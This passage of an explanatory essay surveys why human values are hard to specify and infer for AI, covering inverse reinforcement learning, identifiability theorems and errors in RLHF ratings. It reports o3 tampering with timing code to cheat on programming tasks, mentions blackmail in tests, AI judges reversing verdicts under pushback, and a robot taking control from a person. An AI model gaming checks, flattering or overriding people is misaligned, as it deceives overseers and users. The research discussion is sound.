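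Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that neuroscience could help solve this problem. They distinguish *model-free* valuation, which favors actions that were rewarded before, from *model-based* valuation, which predicts where an action will lead. They cite an experiment by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) in which people's choices in a two-stage gambling game looked like a mixture of the two. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the model-based system might contain a consistent "hidden" set of values, which the cruder model-free system sometimes overrides. Researchers could then infer a person's values from the model-based system and ignore the influence of the other.

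Later results make this less promising. When Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) gave players clearer instructions for the same kind of game, their choices became almost entirely model-based. Some of the apparent habit in earlier experiments may have come from players who misunderstood the rules. In addition, people who answer the disease problem have never had to choose between such programs before, so they have no habit to follow, yet the wording still sways them. It seems that deliberate thought can be inconsistent even when habit is not involved.

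### Complex, hidden or biased

Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values are "difficult to specify", but their evidence bears on three separate claims.

The first reason is that values are complex. In Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the wish comes true when the building explodes. The wisher also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things that nobody would think to mention. This problem is not a cognitive bias, because even a person with perfect self-knowledge and judgement would need a very long list.

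Another claim is that people can't learn what they value through introspection. The best evidence for this is choice blindness. It is relevant to bias because people give a confident explanation instead of saying they don't know, and an engineer who asks them what they want can't easily tell a true explanation from an invented one.

The remaining claim is that people give biased accounts of their values, since their answers change with the wording and order of the questions. Each difficulty needs a different remedy. A machine could learn a complex value from many examples, and watching what people do might reveal a value they can't describe. But neither method would correct a bias in the examples or the behaviour.

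### Hibbard's smiling faces

A dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, shows how easily these claims are confused. In 2001 Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. In the 2006 draft of his chapter on AI, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

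Hibbard objected to the criticism by email, and Yudkowsky (2006) quoted and answered his points in *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had compared his idea to the story of the army's tank network, although he had never proposed using such a network. Yudkowsky replied that the problem applied generally to machines that learn from labelled examples, and that Hibbard had not described an algorithm that avoided it.

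Hibbard also thought the smiley faces were absurd. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, machines will recognise human expressions better than people do, and a molecular picture will certainly not fool them. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would not be fooled. Its choice would be foolish only in the sense of being far from what the programmers had in mind, which the machine can learn only from the examples. While it is still weak, it can't make molecular faces, so nobody gets the chance to label one as "not a smile". By the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it.

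Finally, Hibbard said his views had changed. In a 2004 paper he had proposed that machines keep updating their idea of happiness, guided by agreement from the people they currently recognise as human. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between this and the earlier proposal. The new version allows for later correction, but the result depends on which things the machine counts as human and what it counts as their agreement. By 2012 Hibbard was working on the related problem of a machine manipulating its own evidence of success, and he proposed defining the machine's goal in terms of a learned model of the world.

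Later research gave Yudkowsky some support. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune (2015) produced images that look like static or abstract patterns to people. Leading image-recognition networks, which were highly accurate on ordinary photographs, identified these images as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

But the case has little to do with people misunderstanding their own values. Hibbard knew that he wanted people to be happy, and he chose an observable sign of happiness to stand in for it. If Yudkowsky is right, Hibbard's mistake was anthropomorphism, a bias in predicting machines, because he expected the machine to share his sense of which outcomes would be ridiculous.

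### What language models changed

The genie fails because it lacks common sense, but language models have a good deal of it. Someone who asks a chatbot to clear up a messy spreadsheet usually gets a tidy spreadsheet, not an empty one. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher on AI forecasting, argued that this should change people's minds. He distinguished the problem of producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of making an AI system pursue what that function rates highly.

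Barnett argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had presented both problems as hard. Nate Soares, for instance, warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would do what its program specified, which might not match what people intended. Yet GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, could already give sensible answers about which outcomes were good, in plain English that anyone could inspect. Barnett thought it was well on the way to solving the first problem, though he did not claim that it cared about human values.

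Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never doubted a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of values matters because it makes them harder to instil as the system's goals, and good predictions don't change that. Another commenter pointed out that a program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. Others answered that a language model, unlike the stranger, could have all the relevant context and keep up with the machine it was advising.

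A year later, Barnett restated his case in terms of behaviour. He wrote that people had expected an AI system to follow a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme, but that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. This version is harder to answer by distinguishing what a model knows from what motivates it, because it is about what the models do.

AI models don't always do what people want, even when they can identify it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its work. When the testers asked o3 ten times whether this was in line with the user's intentions, it answered no every time. This is a small but direct demonstration that the problem was not o3's understanding of the goal, so a better description of the goal would not have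 helped.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online resources, they argue that training leaves an AI with many motives that have little in common with human ones. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a model that mostly does what people want during training may not do so at all once it is more capable.

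Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that no behaviour by present models seems to count against this theory. They note that a colleague who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They add that the misconduct Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on code, looks human rather than alien. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. Their demand for testable predictions is fair, but humanlike motives can also lead a model to cheat, so their reply doesn't show that a model that knows what users want will do it.

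Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that a system with strange motives might still behave safely. But in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, he shares their alarm at the idea of having to rely on it. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats the difficulty of alignment as a question they have not settled.

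Language models have weakened the claim that values are too complex to convey. A developer no longer has to list everything a rescuer should care about, because the model has learned most of it from human writing. But the models may still have human biases. Barnett's standard for success is judgement close to that of "an average human", whose judgement depends on how a question is worded.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared several language models with people on realistic moral dilemmas and found that the models can be more biased. The models preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not, so their advice could reverse when the researchers asked the same question the other way round. The researchers compared versions of a model and traced both biases to the later training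 that turns a model into a chatbot. A developer who used such a model to define what is good would therefore need to check it for biases of its own as well as those it had picked up from people.

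## Inferring goals from behaviour that contains errors

People who can't state their values still act on them. Someone who has never considered how much an extra hour of sleep is worth to her roughly judges its value every night when she sets the alarm. A machine might therefore learn what people want by watching what they do.

The main technique for inferring goals from behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published algorithms for IRL in 2000, wanted to model how people and animals learn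 and to give machines reward functions for acting well in a particular domain. Engineers have since used IRL to infer from human driving what a self-driving car should aim for on unfamiliar roads.

A program could instead copy people, but it would be of little use in situations that nobody has demonstrated, and it would never do better than the person it copies. A machine with the right goal can handle new situations and outperform the person. This ability also makes errors more serious. A program that copies a person repeats their mistakes about as often as they make them, but a machine that has inferred the wrong goal from those mistakes may pursue it far more competently than the person ever did.

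### The noisy-choice model

Nobody can infer a goal from an action without assuming something about how goals lead to actions. If the observer assumes that people always choose the best option, a single slip rules out the true reward function. Most researchers therefore assume that people usually choose well but sometimes slip. The standard formula, known as *Boltzmann rationality*, is

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

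Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action *a*, R(a) is the reward it brings her, and exp is the exponential function. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must be scaled to make the probabilities of all the available actions add up to 1. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how closely her choices follow the reward. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If one dish is worth 2 to her and another is worth 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. When an action has later consequences, the total reward she can expect after taking it replaces R(a).

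An observer runs the formula backwards. For two options,

R(a) − R(b) = ln(P(a)/P(b)) / β

where ln is the natural logarithm. If someone orders fish rather than pasta nine times out of ten and β is 1, fish is worth 2.2 more to her than pasta. A close relative of this formula turns raters' comparisons into the reward models used in RLHF.

The formula handles random error well. But for every β above zero, it gives the better option a higher probability, so an observer who uses it must conclude that a person most values what she chooses most often. If a systematic error leads her to choose the worse option more than half the time, the observer gets her preference backwards. Changing β within this range changes the strength of the inferred preference but not its direction, and more data only makes the observer more certain. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that machine learning is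 good at predicting what it can observe, but that this does not guarantee it infers hidden quantities correctly. For example, a model could predict every lunch a person buys and still be wrong about what she wants to eat.

### A doughnut now or a salad later

People *discount* future rewards, valuing them less the longer the wait. In *exponential* discounting, each extra step of waiting shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward *r* that arrives after *t* steps has a present value of r/(1 + kt), where *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay.

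Suppose k = 1. A doughnut brings pleasure worth 6 as soon as the person gets it, while a salad brings benefits worth 10 three steps later.

| When the person chooses | Doughnut | Salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the counter | 6/(1 + 0) = 6 | 10/(1 + 3) = 2.5 | Doughnut |
| Ten steps ahead | 6/(1 + 10) = 0.55 | 10/(1 + 13) = 0.71 | Salad |

Her preference switches when the doughnut is three and a half steps away. An exponential discounter would never switch, because ten more steps of waiting would shrink both values by the same factor. Strack and Taubinsky trace interest in such reversals to Robert Strotz, who asked in 1955 whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will keep to it.

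Suppose an observer sees only her choices at the counter and assumes that she is noisily rational and does not discount the future. At β = 1 she takes the doughnut on about 97 days out of 100, so the observer infers that it is worth 3.5 more to her than the salad. In fact the salad is worth 4 more. A machine acting on this inference would order doughnuts for next week, though she would turn them down if asked today. If the observer also sees her advance orders, no single pair of values with a steady discount rate fits both sets of choices, so the observer has to dismiss some of them as noise.

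An observer who knows that she discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1 infers her values more accurately. Her choice at the counter implies that she values the salad less than 4 times as much as the doughnut, and her advance order implies that she values it more than 1.27 times as much. The true ratio, 1.67, falls within this range. The observer concludes that she values the salad more and takes the doughnut because it is close. Real people are harder to interpret. *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (Wiegand, 2026) measured discounting repeatedly and found that it varies systematically within the same person, so a *k* estimated in one month may not fit the next. People may also change their minds because something new has happened, such as a missed breakfast.

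### Building the bias into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers preferences in the same way as the second observer. Its data are the paths that simulated people take around a small map in search of lunch. Each person chooses by the noisy formula and may discount hyperbolically or hold false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. Hyperbolic discounters are either *naive* or *sophisticated*. A naive discounter expects her future self to share her present preferences. She sets out for the vegetarian café by the shortest path, but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A sophisticated discounter foresees that she would go in, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

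The program starts with a range of possible values for a walker's tastes, beliefs, type, discount rate and level of noise. After watching a walk, it shifts probability towards the combinations that make the walk likely. In one test, it saw someone eat twice at a doughnut shop and once at the café, which she reached by a long detour. A version that ignored time inconsistency counted meals, inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. The full version put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59, because someone who likes doughnuts best has no reason to avoid a doughnut shop.

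To find out whether such inferences were plausible, Evans and his co-authors showed people the same walks. A group of 120 participants, who knew that the walker liked the café and knew the area, rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Others, who lacked this background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly. In the three-meal test, 54% of 50 participants thought that the walker preferred the café.

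That last figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. The experiments also measure agreement with human judges rather than accuracy, because the invented walkers have no preferences beyond those the researchers give them. If the judges share a mistaken idea of what tempts people, a program that matches their judgments will be wrong too. Evans and colleagues list a better standard as one of their priorities. Still, the example shows that people's most frequent choice need not be the one they value most, and that a program can account for this if someone specifies which bias to look for.

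### Behaviour fixes only a pair

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot work out a person's biases and values together from behaviour alone.

One model divides a person into a reward function *R* and a decision procedure *p*, called a *planner*, which contains all her rationality and biases. The planner takes in a reward function and produces a *policy* π, which specifies what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and wants to recover *R*.

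Their assumptions favour the observer, who already knows the person's whole policy and how the world responds to every action, and so would learn nothing by watching longer. They also assume that the person always does the same thing in the same situation, and that any function from rewards to policies could be her planner. Under these assumptions, every reward function is compatible with her policy π, because one can define a planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

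Several very different pairs therefore explain the same lunches:

| Decision procedure | What the person values | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient | Salad 10, doughnut 6 | Order the salad in advance |
| Fully rational | Each thing she does, at the moment she does it (1 point, and 0 for anything else) | Leave her alone |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst option | Anything except what she does (−1 point for each thing she does, and 0 for anything else) | Make her do something else |
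| Following a fixed script | Nothing | No help is possible |
| Impatient, but with every value reversed | Salad −10, doughnut −6 | Keep salads away from her |

All five predict the same behaviour but recommend incompatible kinds of help. Some ambiguity in IRL is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which action is best. Observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes other kinds. The ambiguity here is neither harmless nor removable in this way, because a change in the assumed planner can offset any change in the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a further theorem to show how badly a machine could do as a result. A machine's *regret* is the reward it forgoes by not acting in the best way. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

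The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do to rule out absurd theories. The impatient walker seems a simpler explanation than someone who hates everything she does. To test this approach, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity K as the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, a standard measure called *Kolmogorov complexity*.

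The proof has two halves. First, a program that writes out any pair (p, R) that fits needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to produce the policy. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Second, a program that writes out the policy needs only a few more lines to produce the degenerate pairs. For the fixed script, it wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero everywhere. For the fully rational person, it awards a point to whatever the policy does. Putting the halves together,

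K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + a small constant

so the absurd explanations are always among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so the true pair and its exact opposite are also about equally simple. The argument needs a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the true pair has a one-letter name.

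Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this informally. A true account of a person would have to record, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts her offer for chocolate more than her offer for wine, and by exactly how much. The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion does not depend on it. Even if it is false, the true pair is at best as simple as its opposite, so a preference for simplicity cannot single out the true pair.

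### Assumptions that break the tie

People infer each other's wishes all the time, often correctly, although the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could derive from behaviour alone. Ordinary IRL makes such an assumption with β, and the lunch program makes others with its hyperbolic formula and its two types of walker. The practical question is how much damage a slightly wrong assumption does.

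Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, have worked out how wrong an observer's model of behaviour can be, for several common models, before the observer infers the wrong goals. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an observer who assumes perfect rationality can go wrong if the behaviour departs from it at all, while the noisy-choice model tolerates many kinds of departure. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), is less reassuring because it shows that even a slightly wrong discount rate removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one, although an error of any size in β, which sets how noisy the choices are, does not.

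Knowing the bias exactly does not always help either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so a naive person joins. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Someone who likes being a member and has no interest in exercise could behave the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment with a fixed end, even unlimited data and the correct hyperbolic model cannot distinguish between some rewards that would call for different behaviour from a patient person. The lunch observer avoided this ambiguity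 by assuming that each food has the same value whenever it is eaten.

The right extra information removes the ambiguity about a person's rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports one way to do this, due to van der Laan and colleagues, in which the observer knows some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. This fixes the zero point, which determines the other rewards. But the observer has to learn which behaviour has zero expected reward from a source other than the person's choices.

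A bias can help an observer infer a person's goals if the observer understands the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever reward she prefers, so the observer can't learn her preference from her path. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the reward she prefers, so the observer can tell which one it is. The inference goes wrong when the observer treats the optimist as rational.

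### Asking people, and listening to their regrets

What people say is an obvious source of extra evidence about their goals. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model might predict her purchases perfectly and still fail to capture what she values, but a short conversation would probably reveal it.

This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because their framework treats speech as another kind of behaviour. A fully rational smoker who enjoys saying "I wish I could stop" fits the data as well as one who means it. To use the smoker's stated regret as evidence, the observer has to assume that people are usually sincere and fairly well informed about themselves. Most people would accept that assumption, though choice blindness shows that it can fail.

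Looking inside the person might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She might think her cards are stronger than Bob's and want his money. Or she might judge from his confidence that he has the winning hand, and want to flatter him by losing. Different calculations lead her to the same action. To tell these apart, an observer would first have to know which activity in her brain represents "Bob's cards", and nobody knows how to read that in general.

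Researchers have begun to build questions into the process. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from demonstrations, then directs the demonstrator's attention to features of the task that the first round left unclear. Its learning program uses different β values for guided and unguided demonstrations, on the assumption that people are more careful about what they have just been told to consider. The researchers set both values using simulated human feedback, so it remains unclear how well the assumption describes real demonstrators.

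Language models may supply many normative assumptions because they learn from human writing. A model can recognise breaking a diet as a lapse without anyone specifying a formula for hyperbolic discounting. A developer who relies on this assumes that common opinion about who is being irrational is roughly right.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, then used it to infer the reward. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add assumptions. They assumed in every version that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also assumed that the observer knows what the person was trying to achieve in some of those tasks. In another, the network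 starts out imitating a rational planner and then adapts to the person's behaviour.

The demonstrators were simulated agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. There were twelve kinds, including rational, short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolic ones, each with and without random noise. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the goal the method inferred.

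| What the observer's network assumes or learns | Average score | Score for noisy, naive hyperbolic demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Learns the planner, with some goals known | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| Learns the planner, starting from rationality | 86.4% | 75.8% |
| Learns the planner, with neither aid | 2.6% | 2.6% |

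The last row is consistent with the theorem, though difficulties in training the network may also have contributed. Learning beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the network planned poorly. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect rationality, the score for rational demonstrators rose from under 90% to 98.1%. The exact method also scored between 87% and 99% for biased demonstrators without noise, usually well ahead of learning, because most of them still ended up at the best square. It often did badly with noisy demonstrators, scoring only 8.7% for those whose only flaw was noise. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, combining learning with known facts about human biases would work better than learning alone. They did not test real people, who are unlikely to plan the same way at work, in traffic and at lunch.

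More recent work relaxes other assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates from people's actions how their attention is skewed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a new subscriber trying different kinds of film. They first assume only that the subscriber's choices become, on average, as good as always picking her favourite kind. An observer can then learn her favourite, but nothing reliable about how much she likes the other kinds. If she watches only thrillers, she may dislike comedies or enjoy them just as much.

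If her choices instead follow the noisy formula and her estimates of her own tastes improve fast enough, the observer can recover her whole reward function, and the average error shrinks over time. Her occasional second choices provide the missing information. These results are mathematical, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the noisy formula does not capture the limits on human reasoning. Neither case covers systematic error that never fades, as with a taste for doughnuts at the counter.

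### Error or value?

Every method so far needs someone to decide which patterns in behaviour belong to the planner and which to the reward. Owain Evans, interviewed in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. The person might be biased or might value living for the moment, and IRL alone can't distinguish the two.

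Goals are easiest to infer from mistaken behaviour when the mistake comes from a false belief. Shah and his co-authors describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She wanted to meet the deadline but misjudged how long the work would take, and the time it actually took shows that her estimate was wrong. Correcting for that error does not mean overruling her values.

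It is harder to say when impatience is an error. A person who discounts future rewards at a constant rate is consistent, so others may disapprove but have little ground for calling the preference a mistake. Hyperbolic discounting does produce inconsistent choices, but the inconsistency does not show which choice was wrong. The same person may order a salad at one time and grab a doughnut at another, and Skalse and Abate point out that "better" no longer has a single meaning for such a person. People sometimes pay to remove their own options, which helps to show which choices they regard as mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) gives the example of hiring a personal trainer to force oneself out of bed at six. Someone who trusted herself to get up would not need to pay, so the payment is good evidence that a client regards her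 morning reluctance as a fault, although this is her view in the evening, when she hires the trainer.

*Loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can reflect a real preference or an error. Suppose someone refuses a coin toss that would win her £150 or lose her £100, giving up £25 on average. If losing £100 would hurt her more than winning £150 would please her, refusing serves her well, and a machine managing her savings should respect it. If she would soon get over the loss but doesn't expect to, she has misjudged how she would feel. In other cases the loss is only a framing effect. Suppose a shop charges £102 by card and £100 in cash. A customer who happily forgoes a "cash discount" but refuses to pay a "card surcharge" is reacting to the label, and would probably agree if someone pointed this out.

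Pointing out an apparent error does not always settle whether it is one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. They also cite systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour. A designer who sorts a user's habits into errors and values is therefore making a judgement that depends on background and on how someone presents the question.

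Treating people's errors as values leads to systems that feed their worst habits. Davey recounts that when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies for her research, YouTube's autoplay offered her white nationalist propaganda and Holocaust denial. The opposite mistake, treating values as errors, leads to a machine that overrules people for their own good. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served an irrational person's inferred preferences would have a reason to take control away from her. A machine that stays uncertain about her goal and checks with her first, as in assistance games, has less reason to do so, but it still needs a rule for what to infer when her answer and her behaviour disagree.

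## Errors in human ratings, and what training does with them

A machine that learns from people's everyday behaviour has to infer which of their actions were mistakes. Most developers of language models instead ask people to compare answers. These raters don't face immediate temptations, such as food when they are hungry, but they often have only a few minutes to judge an answer to a question they have never thought about. Their choices help to set the model's goal. How much one rater's errors matter depends on whether other raters share them.

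### What a rating records

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not record a preference. They sort ratings into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view and responds only because the task requires it. A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms while answering. A *measurement artefact* comes from the task itself, for example when a rater misreads the instructions. A *genuine preference* is a real view, which usually stays much the same when the question is repeated or reworded. A developer who could tell the types apart would discard the non-attitudes, redesign the questions that produce constructed preferences and artefacts, and train on the genuine preferences.

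Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistent ratings are in two public datasets where the same person had rated very similar items. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a request to a chatbot is, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a person's scores for two similar items as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. They found inconsistent scores in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

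In 44 cases in PRISM, a rater gave inconsistent scores to identical answers to the same prompt. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave nobody a reason to hold a view, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. The researchers classified four other cases as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures cover only unstable ratings, so they do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. Random scores for greetings are fairly harmless, since they add noise without pushing a model in any direction.

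The harm ratings are more worrying. PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, and a rater's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Less consistent raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests.

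This does not show that the remaining raters were right, because a person can be consistently too strict. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also accept that comparing two concrete answers, the usual task in RLHF, can be easier than scoring harm in the abstract, especially when one answer is clearly better.

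Comparisons have problems of their own. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of a widely used set of comparisons published by Anthropic in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Some labels were plain mistakes. For example, when a user who liked the idea of board games on a date asked what else the chatbot would recommend, the original rater preferred an answer about more board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. But when Yeh and colleagues' own annotators disagreed, it was usually because they applied different criteria, set different thresholds for the same criterion, or faced a question of taste. In other cases both answers were harmful or false, but the original raters had no way to say so and had to pick one.

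### Raters who miss a swapped answer

A rater with a firm preference should notice if someone reverses it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this by adapting the choice-blindness experiment, which originally used photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared twenty pairs of chatbot answers from the Anthropic dataset. After four of each person's choices, the next page displayed the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

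The participants' explanations make the result less dramatic. In about 35% of the swaps, the explanation fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, even though the person had not objected to the swap. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the substituted answer. Another 35.5% were too vague to trace to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models first sorted the explanations, which is a weakness, though Wu reports that people checked the results by hand.

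Missing a swap also does not show that the original choice was wrong. Someone can choose the better answer for a good reason, then forget the details or trust what is on the page. On a real rating platform nobody swaps the answers, and the label comes from the first click. The experiment does suggest that asking raters to justify their choices is a poor way to check the labels. Wu also found more direct evidence about the labels themselves. The participants agreed with the dataset's original labels on only 56% of the pairs, when guessing would give 50%.

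Many developers now use AI models as raters, partly to save money, so Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen of them. After a model had compared two answers and explained its choice, Wu told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could check the claim against their own explanation earlier in the conversation. When Wu left out the explanation and kept only the choice, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 52%. Six of the fifteen detected the false claim almost every time in both versions.

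Most models did much worse when Wu described their choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which this test worked as planned, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. Changing a verdict is not always a mistake when two answers are close, but a judge that does so whenever someone disagrees is of little use as a replacement for human raters.

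### Random errors in the labels

In a third experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by training two small models on the Anthropic comparisons, with the labels of up to half the pairs swapped at random. The *margin*, which is how much higher the reward model scores the answer that raters preferred, halved with about 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. But the usual test, which is how often the reward model ranks new pairs as the raters did, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

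Wu presents this as damage that the standard test hides, but a simple calculation suggests a milder reading. Random swaps work like the misread memories in Costello and Watts's account, pulling every share towards one half. If 80% of raters prefer an answer and 30% of labels are wrong, 62% of the labels still favour it. Random errors weaken the evidence without reversing it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, and at half no evidence is left. Consistent with this, Wu found that with half the labels swapped, picking the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 64 was no better than picking one at random, although the highest score kept rising as the number of answers grew.

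Which labels are wrong matters as well as how many. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, but reversing the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. The small-margin reversal resembles a bias more than random swapping does, because a bias usually changes the label in close cases. But it does not test a shared bias, which would push the labels towards answers with a particular feature.

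### Working conditions as a source of shared error

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' working conditions could produce a shared bias. People who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide, with heavy workloads and little support, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If this affects 20% of ratings, and makes a comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those ratings, its overall win rate rises by 3 points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because the same share of ratings would still be affected.

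Shared conditions would also make raters' judgements more alike, so a developer would learn less from each additional rater. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1. Together they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the problem, because a shared bias increases agreement.

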